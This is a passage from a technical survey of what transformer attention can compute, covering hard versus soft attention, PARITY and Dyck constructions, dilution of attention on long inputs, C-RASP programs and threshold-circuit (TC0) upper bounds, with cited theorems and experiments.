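| Tokens may also attend to themselves | star-free languages in which repeating a symbol on the spot never matters | loses (ab)\* |
| Sine and cosine position encodings with rational frequencies | all languages in AC⁰ that a finite automaton can recognise | gains (aa)\* |
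| Any position encodings with finitely many different values | temporal logic plus arbitrary properties of single positions | gains #aᵐ#bᵐ# |

Real models let tokens attend to themselves, as in the first row, but they usually also have position encodings, which can distinguish repeated symbols.

Barceló and colleagues had earlier shown that encoders with no mask and arbitrary position encodings recognise at least every language that first-order logic can define with the help of arbitrary properties of single positions, such as "is divisible by 3" (summarised in Lin and Barcelo, 2025, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*). The proof again builds the model up formula by formula, but without a mask the heads must find the nearest match from the position encodings alone. For an operator that refers to later positions, the proof gives position i the angle π(1 − 2⁻ⁱ)/10.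 Every later position is then closer in angle to i than every earlier one, and the next position is closest of all. The gaps between neighbouring positions halve with each token, so the encoding needs about one bit of precision per token, far more than log precision allows.

Position encodings also let hard attention recognise palindromes, which no finite automaton can do. In the construction by Hao and colleagues, each token in the first layer attends to the token equally far from the other end of the string and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second layer, the last token attends to a position with a recorded difference, if there is one.

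### Which way ties go

In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed that breaking ties to the left instead of the right makes a masked model without position encodings strictly weaker. If all earlier tokens have the same score, a rightmost head reads the previous token, while a leftmost head reads the first. No leftmost head can read the previous token from every position.

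Rightmost heads can simulate leftmost ones in two steps. The first head marks every position that has an earlier match. The leftmost match is the only match without a mark, so the second head can select it.

When attention breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position, the model is equivalent to temporal logic with only one temporal operator, "at some earlier position". Automata for these languages never return to a state once they have left it. The model can check whether a string starts with *a*, or whether an *a* comes somewhere before a *b*. If it computes its answer at an end marker, it cannot check whether the string ends in *a*. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes the same limit for the logic.

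Ryvkin points out that the direction of tie-breaking no longer matters when position encodings are unrestricted. For each input length, only finitely many scores are possible, so there is a smallest gap between two different scores. Adding a bonus that grows with position but stays below this gap breaks every tie to the right without changing any other comparison.

### Soft attention with a fixed number of bits

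Li and Cotterell (2025) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that the logic with only "at some earlier position" also describes both soft and average-hard attention. Their result assumes fixed precision, no position encodings, and that each token attends only to strictly earlier ones. At fixed precision, averaging therefore recognises no more languages than leftmost hard attention, and rightmost hard attention is stronger than both.

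The reason is that fixed precision rounds very small weights to zero. Only a bounded number of tokens can have positive weight, so the head cannot count without limit. Even checking whether any earlier token satisfies some condition takes more than one layer, because a head that attends to all the matches returns nothing if there are too many. Li and Cotterell get round this with a second head. Suppose that a head can attend to only one token before its weights vanish:

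| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token satisfies the condition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head detects an earlier match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head detects an earlier "both" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head detects something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails from position 4 on because two earlier tokens match. This early failure means that few positions can have a 1 in the "both" row, so the second head can safely attend to all of them. The last row is correct at every position.

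Soft attention can do more if the numbers may grow with the input length n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) considers scores that differ by at least 1 unless they tie. Adding j/(2n) to the score of position j and multiplying the result by 2γn brings softmax close to rightmost hard attention. The error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, which is less than 0.0002 of that value for γ = 10. This requires position encodings and scores that grow in proportion to n.

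Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of the kind their theorem covers on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The best of 15 runs was perfect for each of the five languages that such transformers can recognise according to the theorem, and for none of the seven that they cannot. The best run reached 100% on a task about the first symbol, 64.8% on the corresponding task about the last symbol, and 52.1% on PARITY. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, had a perfect run for each of the twelve languages.

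The theorem does not fully explain this striking match. The models used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for attention to cover all 500 tokens, so the rounding that the proof relies on did not happen in these tests. The failures may come from training.

### Brackets that nest only a few levels deep

Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of one or two was among the languages excluded in that experiment. Rightmost hard attention can recognise Dyck languages with any fixed maximum depth D, even with many kinds of bracket. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* gives a construction with D + 1 layers that matches brackets from the inside out.

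Each of the first D layers finds, for every bracket, the nearest unmatched bracket on its left and on its right. To find the one on the left, a head gives position j the score j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if an earlier layer has already matched the bracket at j and 0 if not. Subtracting 1 puts every matched bracket below every unmatched one, so the nearest unmatched bracket has the highest score. The layer then compares each opening bracket with the one found on its right, and each closing bracket with the one found on its left. If one opens and the other closes, the layer marks them as matched when they are of the same kind and as an error when they are not.

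In ([][]), the first layer matches the two pairs of square brackets. The second layer matches the round brackets, since everything between them is already matched. The last layer checks for errors and unmatched brackets, and the model accepts the string if there are none. A string nested more than D deep still has unmatched brackets at this point, so the model rejects it.

The same paper's lower bound on the precision of position encodings, mentioned earlier in connection with Hahn's method, is wrong. Yang and colleagues recognise brackets nested two deep with masks and no position encodings, and Binghui Peng, one of the paper's authors, has confirmed that a lemma in the bound's proof is false.

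Soft attention needs only two layers for any D, if the precision grows with log n. In this second construction, the model predicts the next bracket instead of classifying a finished string. The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives the current depth divided by the position. Layer normalisation removes the division and turns the depth into an angle. In the second layer, each token attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which must be closed next.

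Trained models can learn this task with suitable position encodings. With eight kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of ten, transformers trained on strings of length up to 700 predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on strings of length up to 1,400, but only when the position encoding was a single number proportional to the position. Those with sine and cosine encodings or learned encodings did well at the training lengths but failed on longer strings. On ordinary text, the single-number encoding gave a slightly higher loss than learned encodings (1.55 against 1.31).

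The depth limit matters for human language because clauses can nest like brackets. In "the key that the guard that the king hired lost is gold", the verbs must pair with their subjects in reverse order. But studies of real sentences find that this kind of nesting rarely goes deeper than three levels, and the hard-attention construction needs only four layers to handle that depth. The impossibility result for unlimited Dyck languages is therefore no reason to expect transformers to fail at ordinary grammar, and their success with grammar does not show that hierarchy is unimportant in language. Real sentences are still harder than bracket strings because their words are not labelled as opening or closing a clause, so the model has to work that out first.

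## Why averaging weakens the effect of any one token

Soft attention gives every token a positive weight, so fixing a few tokens cannot make a head ignore all the others, as fixing them can with hard attention. But the weights must sum to 1, so in a long input most are tiny. Unless the scores grow with the input length, even the token with the highest score gets a tiny weight. Hahn showed that changing one earlier token in an input of n tokens moves the vector from which the model computes its answer by at most a constant divided by n.

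### How far one token can move the answer

Suppose all scores lie between −A and A, however long the input is. A weight is largest when one token scores A and the other n − 1 tokens score −A, so no weight exceeds

eᴬ / (eᴬ + (n − 1)e⁻ᴬ) ≤ e²ᴬ / (n − 1).

With A = 2, this limit is about 5.5% for a thousand tokens and 0.0055% for a million.

Now change token i and consider a first-layer head at some other position. Let α be the weight of token i, v its value, and r the weighted average of all the other values. The head returns

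αv + (1 − α)r = r + α(v − r).

Changing token i does not change r, because the other tokens keep their scores and therefore their proportions, so the output can change only through the term α(v − r). If no value vector is longer than V, then v − r has length at most 2V both before and after the change, and the output moves by at most 4V·e²ᴬ/(n − 1). The feed-forward network can enlarge this difference by at most a fixed factor. After one layer, the vector at every position other than i therefore moves by O(1/n), meaning at most a constant divided by n. The vector at position i moves by a constant amount, because the layer adds the heads' outputs to each token's own vector.

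In the second layer, three changes can affect a head at another position. The vector at i is very different, but its weight is O(1/n). Each of the other vectors has moved by O(1/n), and so has their average. The scores of these other tokens have also shifted by O(1/n), which multiplies each of their weights by a factor within O(1/n) of 1. Since the weights sum to 1, the total shift in weight is also O(1/n). The three effects therefore add up to O(1/n), with a larger constant. The same argument works for any fixed number of layers. Hahn's written proof compares the values while holding the weights fixed, so it omits the effect of shifting weights, but including it changes only the constant.

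The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Embeddings and position encodings stay within fixed bounds as n grows. Otherwise the scores could grow too.
- The functions applied at each token can stretch a difference only by a fixed factor, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Feed-forward networks have it, and so does layer normalisation with a positive ε, but not with ε = 0.
- The weight matrices and the numbers of layers and heads are the same at every length, and the model does not multiply its scores by anything that grows with n.
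- The changed token is not the last one, whose own vector carries the answer.
- Every token attends to the whole input. Under a causal mask, the second token averages over only two tokens, so a change in the first can affect it strongly. Token j then moves by up to a constant over j, and averaging these changes in the next layer gives (log n)/n instead of 1/n. Further layers can add further factors of log n, but the influence still tends to zero.

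Hahn's bound has a large constant. For L layers with H heads, the bound is HᴸC²ᴸD/n, where D is the size of the change in the embedding and C = 2(1 + e²ᴬ + λ). Here λ is the largest factor by which the feed-forward network can stretch a difference. For two layers with one head each, A = 2 and λ = 1, the bound is about 160 million × D/n. This is uninformative for inputs shorter than a hundred million tokens, so the theorem shows that one token's effect must eventually become small, but not how long the input must be before it does.

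### Low confidence with perfect accuracy

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. The loss on a symbol is 0 bits if the model was certain of it, and 1 bit if the model split its probability evenly between that symbol and one other.

Hahn applied the influence bound to this loss. For PARITY, he considered a process that emits random bits and can stop only when the number of 1s so far is even. The model predicts the next symbol, which may be "stop", from the bits so far. Flipping one early bit changes whether stopping is possible, but it moves the model's probabilities by only O(1/n). As the strings get longer, the loss therefore approaches that of a model that ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of each symbol.

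For Dyck-2, the result is milder. After the prefix ([] the next symbol can be ) but not ], while after [[] it can be ] but not ). The two prefixes are equally likely and differ in one early token. On long prefixes like these, the model gives nearly the same prediction in both cases, so the choice between the two closing brackets adds at least about 1 bit to its loss on average. It adds nothing to an ideal predictor's loss, because the prefix determines the correct bracket. Prefixes that end in a closing bracket and still have an open one occur at a constant rate, so the model's loss stays above the optimum by a constant amount. The model can still do better than chance. For example, when the prefix ends in an opening bracket, the bracket to be matched is the last token, to which the bound does not apply.

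Neither result limits accuracy. A model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.500001 makes no mistakes, although its loss is almost exactly 1 bit. Hahn noted that proving limits on soft attention as strong as his limits on hard attention would settle a major open problem in circuit complexity. No such limit on accuracy exists for PARITY itself.

### Soft-attention transformers that compute PARITY

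Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer with soft attention that decides PARITY correctly at every length. It accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. An extra classification token stands at position 0, and n counts this token too. The position encoding consists of i/n and (−1)ⁱ. If the string has k 1s, the model works as follows:

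1. A first-layer head averages over all tokens equally. This gives k/n and, because there is exactly one classification token, 1/n.
2. At position i, the feed-forward network computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), all divided by n. The result is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so the network marks position k.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. Each averages the marks, and the model subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's. The difference is positive exactly when k is odd.

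For the string 011, n is 4 and k is 2, so position 2 has a mark of 1/4. If each head gives a score of 1 to its own positions and −1 to the others, the odd head gives position 2 a weight of 0.06 and the even head gives it 0.44. The odd head's weight minus the even head's, multiplied by the mark, is about −0.095, so the model rejects the string.

This final number is the margin, the amount by which the model's score clears the threshold. For even n, it is about 1.5/n² with the same head settings. At n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. When Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits, its accuracy was perfect, but its loss quickly approached 1 bit as the strings got longer.

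They then restored the margin with layer normalisation. An added layer puts the score s in one entry of the vector, −s in another, and zeros everywhere else. Normalising with ε = 0 turns the first entry into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), where d is the width, no matter how small s was. Larger output weights can then bring the loss as close to zero as desired. This does not contradict Hahn's lemma, because normalisation with ε = 0 is not Lipschitz-continuous. In practice ε is positive, often 10⁻⁵, which caps the amplification at about 316, so the loss again approaches 1 bit on long strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) also links strong amplification to brittle solutions in training.

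The encoding i/n is awkward because every position gets a new code whenever the length changes, and a model with a causal mask does not know n at most positions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on n at the cost of a third layer. Without i/n, a position has nothing to compare k/n with. They therefore use a head that gives each 0 a weight smaller than that of each 1 by a factor proportional to n. Its average is

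1 / (1 + a/k − a/n),

where a is a small constant. Later steps can compare this with 1/i and so give position k the highest score. The last layer multiplies the scores by a number large enough to put nearly all the weight on position k, where it reads (−1)ᵏ. Kozachinskiy and Steifer did not bound how fast that multiplier must grow, and every token has to attend to the whole input.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed both restrictions with a four-layer model that works with or without a causal mask and needs no layer normalisation. It splits the input into a fixed number of interleaved strings that each have relatively few 1s, finds their parities in parallel, and combines them. The score at the right position exceeds all others by a margin that grows like n⁶. Hahn's bound does not apply because the position encodings grow without limit,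 although only polynomially. Even polynomial growth is a problem on real hardware, because one entry of the encoding at position i is i¹⁰, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number just after position 7,100.

The same paper proves that one layer cannot compute PARITY. In a single layer, each entry of a head's output is a ratio of two sums with one term per token. The final answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, all of bounded degree. A function's average sensitivity is the expected number of bits in a random input that would each change the answer if flipped. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane limits it to √n times a power of log n for functions of this kind. PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, which exceeds that limit when n is large. MAJORITY, which one averaging head can solve, has an average sensitivity of only about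 80 when n is 10,000. The proof holds even with unlimited precision and any position encoding, so Chiang and Cholak's two layers are the minimum.

All these constructions need numbers whose precision grows with the input. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) studies attention with a constant number of bits per stored number and a width that grows like log n. Under these limits, attention alone cannot compute PARITY in one pass. Recent open-weight models such as Qwen3-Next mix attention with recurrent layers, which read the tokens in order and update a fixed-size memory. Steifer analyzed this combination theoretically, using a task in which the model must return the j-th bit of a string, flipped if the number of 1s is odd. The hybrid solves the task in one pass, with one recurrent layer to track the parity and two attention layers to fetch the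 bit.

### How large a lead attention needs

Dilution also affects tasks in which only one token matters. Suppose a head should focus on one token, and the other n − 1 tokens all have the same lower score. If the target's score is higher by g, its weight is eᵍ/(eᵍ + n − 1). For this weight to be 0.9, g must equal ln(9(n − 1)).

| Input length | Lead needed for 90% of the weight | Weight if the lead stays at 6.8 |
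|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.09% |

Every tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points of lead. This growth is slow, but training only on short inputs doesn't reward a model for learning the extra lead.

Chiang and Cholak saw the effect in a very easy task they call FIRST, which is to decide whether a bit string starts with a 1. Transformers trained on 10-bit strings did little better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings. Models trained on shorter strings put less weight on the first position of the long strings, so the other bits could outweigh it.

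Chiang and Cholak remedy this by multiplying all scores by ln n. A lead of g becomes g·ln n, and the target's weight becomes nᵍ/(nᵍ + n − 1). For g = 1 this is just over one half at every length, and for g = 2 it approaches 1. With this change, models trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits all reached perfect accuracy on strings of 1,000 bits. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, scaling raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. Chiang and Cholak never got a transformer to learn PARITY, so their results are evidence that scaling helps a model find one token, but not that it helps with tasks in which every token matters.

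### Dispersion in trained models

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) use the term dispersion for the thinning of attention over long inputs. They prove that it must eventually happen in every softmax head of a transformer with continuous layers and a finite set of possible input vectors. Under these conditions, the attention scores have a fixed maximum and minimum. If these differ by δ, each weight over n tokens lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n.

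The input length at which this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's open-weight Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 across heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. With a spread of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can receive more than about 7% of the weight. But the largest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, respectively. A head with a spread of 14.8 could put 90% of its weight on one token among 290,000, and one with 32.7 could do so at any length in use today. So the theorem does not show that a deployed model must fail to pick out a single token, since one head with a large spread may be enough.

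"Softmax Is Not Enough (for Sharp Out-of-Distribution)" isolates the effect by training a network with a single attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report its class. The sets had up to 16 items in training and many more in testing, and each result comes from ten training runs. The paper also tries an adaptive temperature, which divides the scores by a number below 1 when the weights are too spread out. The formula for that number comes from a curve fitted to examples in which the right item had not received the highest score.

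| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%. The adaptive temperature gave a small but reliable improvement. It helped more when Gemma 2B was fine-tuned with it on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, improving results on nearly all of them.

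*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) examines how dilution affects the last token's vector by comparing a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Once their difference is smaller than the rounding error, the model must respond to both sequences in the same way. This happens at shorter lengths when precision is low. For example, the average of n − 1 ones and a single zero is 1 − 1/n. The 16-bit format common in language models, bfloat16, has no number between 1 − 1/256 and 1, so this average rounds to exactly 1 once n exceeds 512.

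They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. Given a long row of 1s with a 0 at the end and asked for the last element, it began to answer "one" incorrectly when the row reached about 300 elements. It did much better when the 0 came first and it was asked for the first element. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, and for rows of about a hundred 1s or more it often answered 100.

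These failures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the input's length made them unavoidable. Adding a hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 improved the copying results significantly, as did replacing the row of 1s with alternating 1s and 0s. A hint could not have helped if the model had no way to read the 0, so at these lengths the model could evidently still find it, and the wording of the prompt affected whether it did.

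### Sharper attention

Reading only the item with the highest score, which is the limit of softmax at temperature zero, removes dispersion but does not solve the priority task. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained softmax networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items when they read only the top-scoring item. These replications did somewhat worse than the original networks, so the figure matters less than the cause. The networks had learned scores that rose with priority but also varied with class, by 0.002 to 0.006 of the priority range. In a set of 16 evenly spread items, neighbouring priorities differ by about 0.06, so these errors rarely matter. Among 4,096 items the gaps are about 0.00024, so the class often decides which item scores highest.

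Mohsenvand separated this imprecision from dispersion with another task, based on the card game SET. Three cards form a set if, for each attribute such as colour or shape, they are all the same or all different. The model holds one card and must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. A table of 8 cards has 28 possible pairs, and a table of 364 has 66,066. Networks trained on tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of tables of 364. Without retraining, multiplying their scores by 8 raised this to 99.7%, and setting the temperature to zero raised it to 99.8%. In this case the learned scores were good, and averaging caused nearly all the errors. With weights set by hand, a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more, but lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of pairs grew gave the right answer at every size tested.

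A remedy for long inputs may therefore have to improve the scores as well as sharpen the weights. Mohsenvand's layer, cold attention, replaces learned scores with exact comparisons. In the priority task, it counts how many others outrank each item and picks the one with none above it. After training on at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten runs. The best earlier method had reached 62.7% at 4,096 items. However, cold attention needs a vector for every pair of items, and its work grows with the cube of the number of items. A thousand items take about a billion steps per channel in each round.

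A smaller change is to replace only the function that turns scores into weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and gives every token below it a weight of exactly zero. With α = 2, each remaining token's weight is its score minus the threshold. For the scores (2, 2, 0, 1), the threshold is 1.5, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 0 leaves these weights unchanged, whereas under softmax it would cut the weight of each of the top two tokens from 40% to 0.7%. Because irrelevant tokens no longer dilute the relevant ones, the collapse that Barbero and colleagues described need not occur. In a test modelled on theirs, the difference between the two final vectors stayed clearly above zero up to 128,000 tokens with entmax,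 but quickly shrank towards zero with softmax.

A fixed threshold rule can also discard too much. The range of random scores widens as more tokens arrive, so a head that should average over many tokens may keep only a few. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying entmax, where δ is a constant offset and each head computes β and γ from the current token. A positive γ sharpens attention as the input grows, and a negative one counteracts the widening range. They tested the method on associative recall, a task in which a model must look up the values stored with given keys. After training on inputs of 64 tokens, the model answered 95.3% of queries correctly at 65,000 tokens. The method also improved retrieval in small language models at eight times their training length.

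When each head in a language model with 120 million parameters learned its own scaling, the way that scaling varied with n differed widely between heads. For many of them, a multiplier proportional to ln n, as in Chiang and Cholak's remedy, was a poor fit.

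## What averaging can count, and the threshold-circuit ceiling

Averaging makes each token's influence small but keeps proportions, so a single averaging head can solve MAJORITY by comparing the share of 1s with one half. No number of unique-hard layers can solve it. Transformers also learn this solution in training. Merrill and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on strings that averaged about 50 bits, and the models still worked on strings several times as long. They did best without position encodings and worst with sine and cosine encodings.

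### Programs made of counts

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, built a small programming language called C-RASP around this ability. A program is a list of operations, and each operation gives every position i either a truth value or a whole number. Only one operation moves information between positions, the prefix count

#[j ≤ i] P(j),

which is the number of positions up to and including i where P is true. All the others work at a single position. They check which symbol is there, combine truth values with "and" and "not", add, subtract or compare counts, take the smaller or larger of two counts, or choose between two counts according to a truth value. The program accepts the string if its last operation is true at the last position.

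For Dyck-1, a program counts both kinds of bracket and then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. The table lists the program in its first column and shows its run on the string `)(`.

| Operation | 1: ( | 2: ) | 3: ) | 4: ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₍(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₎(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V(i) := A(i) < B(i) | false | false | true | false |
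| N(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D(i) := N(i) = 0 and A(i) = B(i) | false | true | false | false |

At position 4 the two totals are equal again, but N is still 1 because of the violation at position 3, so the program rejects the string.

Similar programs recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free. But no C-RASP program computes PARITY, because adding and comparing counts cannot determine whether a count is even. Altabaa and colleagues note that C-RASP lies strictly inside TC⁰, and that neither C-RASP nor AC⁰ contains the other. Dyck-1 is in C-RASP but not in AC⁰, while AC⁰ circuits can find the previous occurrence of the current token and return the token that came after it, which C-RASP programs cannot do.

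### From a program to attention heads

Every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer with a causal mask, ordinary softmax attention and no position encodings. Yang and Chiang put a start token before the input. When all scores are equal, a head at position i averages over i + 1 tokens, so it returns the count divided by i + 1. The transformer can still add and subtract counts at the same position because they all have the same divisor.

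To test whether C₁ ≤ C₂, the feed-forward network computes C₂ − C₁ + ½ and clips it to the range from −½ to ½. Because counts are whole numbers, the result is ½ if C₁ ≤ C₂ and −½ otherwise. The network actually works with all these quantities divided by i + 1, including the constant ½, which it gets from a head that averages a marker on the start token. Its output is therefore ±½/(i + 1), which layer normalisation scales to ±1. Each level of nested counting takes one layer, so the Dyck-1 program needs two.

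The last step again relies on normalisation with ε = 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a truth value that should be 1 is 0.71 at position 157 and 0.16 at position 999, so a later head that counts such values gets the wrong total. Larger weights before the normalisation only move the problem to later positions. The compilation is therefore exact for the mathematical model but only approximate for the networks in use when inputs are long.

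C-RASP gives a lower bound on what softmax transformers can do, because for every task it can express, some softmax transformer can do the same task. Yang and Chiang also proved a partial converse, that C-RASP can simulate any such transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits.

### Why a fixed number of layers stays inside TC⁰

The proof that AC⁰ circuits can simulate unique hard attention depends on each head copying from a single token. An averaging head can combine any subset of the tokens, so a circuit for it must be able to add n numbers. AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this at constant depth and polynomial size, but majority gates can.

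The simplest case is a transformer of constant width in which every number has at most c log₂ n bits. Take the sum 3 + 1 + 2, or 11 + 01 + 10 in binary. A gate that tests whether the sum is at least k can receive each ones bit on one wire and each twos bit on two wires, so that the number of wires carrying a 1 equals the sum, 6. The tests for k = 1 to 6 succeed and the test for 7 fails, and a few more gates turn this pattern into the binary number 110. In longer numbers, each further bit needs twice as many wires as the one before. The highest of c log₂ n bits needs at most about nᶜ wires, and the sum of n such numbers is smaller than n^(c+1), so the number of wires and tests is polynomial. The circuit has the same number of levels at every input length.

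All other steps involve only a few short numbers at a time. A list circuit, as in the proof for hard attention, can compute any such function by listing its inputs. To simulate a softmax head at position i, a circuit does the following:

1. For every position j, a list circuit computes the score sᵢⱼ from the vectors of the two tokens.
2. Another list circuit computes the exponential of the score, rounded to the available bits.
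3. A third multiplies the exponential by each entry of the value vector.
4. Threshold gates add up the n exponentials and, separately, the n products for each entry.
5. A list circuit divides the second sum by the first.

For average-hard attention, step 2 of the circuit compares all pairs of scores and replaces the exponential with 1 for the tokens with the highest score and 0 for the rest. The two sums are then the total of the highest-scoring tokens' values and the number of those tokens.

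A sum of n numbers is only log₂ n bits longer than the numbers. For example, a million 20-bit integers have a sum of at most 40 bits. The output of a layer is therefore still short enough for list circuits in the next layer. So are the results of the feed-forward network and the normalisation, which also work on one token at a time. Each layer adds a fixed number of levels of gates, and a transformer with L layers needs L times that number. This total does not depend on n, so the whole model is in TC⁰.

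A polynomial-size circuit can still be very large. Adding a million 20-bit numbers this way takes about a trillion tests, each with up to a trillion wires. The ceiling limits how a task's difficulty can grow with length, but we can't use it to predict what a particular model can do with a particular prompt.

### From averaging heads to softmax

William Merrill and colleagues first proved the threshold-circuit ceiling for average-hard attention. Their argument did not cover softmax, because the exponential of a number with few bits can have many bits. Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal extended the proof to softmax by assuming that the model rounds its intermediate results to a number of bits proportional to log n.

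The first circuits were also non-uniform, which makes the bound loose for a transformer, a single finite object. Later proofs, described by Strobl and colleagues, first tightened the bound to circuits that a machine with logarithmic memory can construct. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) then tightened it to the strictest condition in common use, which requires a procedure that answers questions such as "what kind of gate is number 5,000, and does it feed gate 7,000?" in time proportional to log n. This is possible because a transformer repeats the same components at every position. This version of TC⁰ coincides with first-order logic extended by the quantifier "for more than half of all positions x". Every log-precision transformer therefore has an equivalent sentence in this logic. For MAJORITY, the sentence is "for more than half of all positions x, Q₁(x)".

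In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) proved the same bound for softmax attention with polynomially many bits per number. This largely rules out the possibility that the ceiling comes from the short numbers and would vanish with exact arithmetic. List circuits would be too large here, since a number with n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the circuits must do the arithmetic directly. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington had shown in 2002 that uniform TC⁰ circuits can multiply n long integers together and divide one long integer by another.

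To compute eˣ, Chiang splits x into k ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2, so eˣ = 2ᵏ·eʳ. If x = 10, for instance, k is 14, r is about 0.296, and eˣ is 16,384 × 1.3444, or about 22,026. Multiplying by 2ᵏ only shifts the binary point. The circuit approximates eʳ with the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …. The number of terms needed is proportional to the number of bits of precision wanted, and the circuit computes them in parallel and adds them.

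Adding floating-point numbers is harder than adding integers because floating-point numbers can differ enormously in size. The circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks, with wide gaps between the blocks, and adds each block exactly. The block with the largest sum determines the result, unless that sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next block's sum determines which way to round.

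Chiang shows that average-hard attention without layer normalisation stays in TC⁰ even when it uses exact fractions rather than rounded numbers. After L layers, these fractions need at most on the order of p·nᴸ bits, where p is the number of bits in the position encodings. This does not contradict the theorem that average-hard attention with exact fractions can recognise every language, because that theorem allows arbitrary functions at each token, whereas Chiang allows only ordinary feed-forward networks.

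For softmax with exact real numbers, Chiang's bound covers every language that a transformer recognises with a margin (the gap between its yes and no answers) of at least 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p. The two-layer transformer for PARITY has a margin of about 1.5/n², well within this range. A softmax transformer could exceed the ceiling only if its margin were smaller than every such exponentially small bound, and no physical computer could detect a gap that small.

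The ceiling is therefore very robust, but it is less certain which tasks it excludes. Tasks such as the S₅ word problem lie above it only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

### The same computation without bits

Circuits can also carry whole numbers or fractions on their wires instead of bits. *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (Ehrmuth and Strieker, 2026) uses such circuits to describe average-hard attention as arithmetic. The circuits have constant depth and three kinds of gate, which add any number of inputs, multiply two inputs, or return the sign of one input. A layer needs these operations because its dot products multiply pairs of numbers, the signs of differences between scores identify the highest score, and a large addition gate sums the selected values.

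Every such transformer has an equivalent family of these circuits. Conversely, a single transformer can evaluate any circuit from such a family if the input describes the circuit with one vector per wire. For both directions, Ehrmuth and Strieker replace the feed-forward networks with small arithmetic circuits, so the model can also multiply numbers within a token.

This view shows that these transformers cannot exactly compute the product of n numbers for all n, which the TC⁰ bound does not rule out. The product has degree n, but a circuit with d levels of two-input multiplication can only produce polynomials of degree at most 2ᵈ, and sign gates can only switch between such polynomials. TC⁰ circuits can multiply n integers at constant depth because they have access to the individual bits.

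### When transformers reach the ceiling

A transformer with n tokens compares n² pairs per layer. A TC⁰ circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates, and it is hard to see how an ordinary transformer could do that much work in a fixed number of layers. Padding the input with blank tokens lets the model do more work, because it processes them in parallel with the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that average-hard attention with polynomially many blank tokens recognises exactly the languages in uniform TC⁰.

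Their proof evaluates logical formulas. Take the statement that some 1 comes before some 0:

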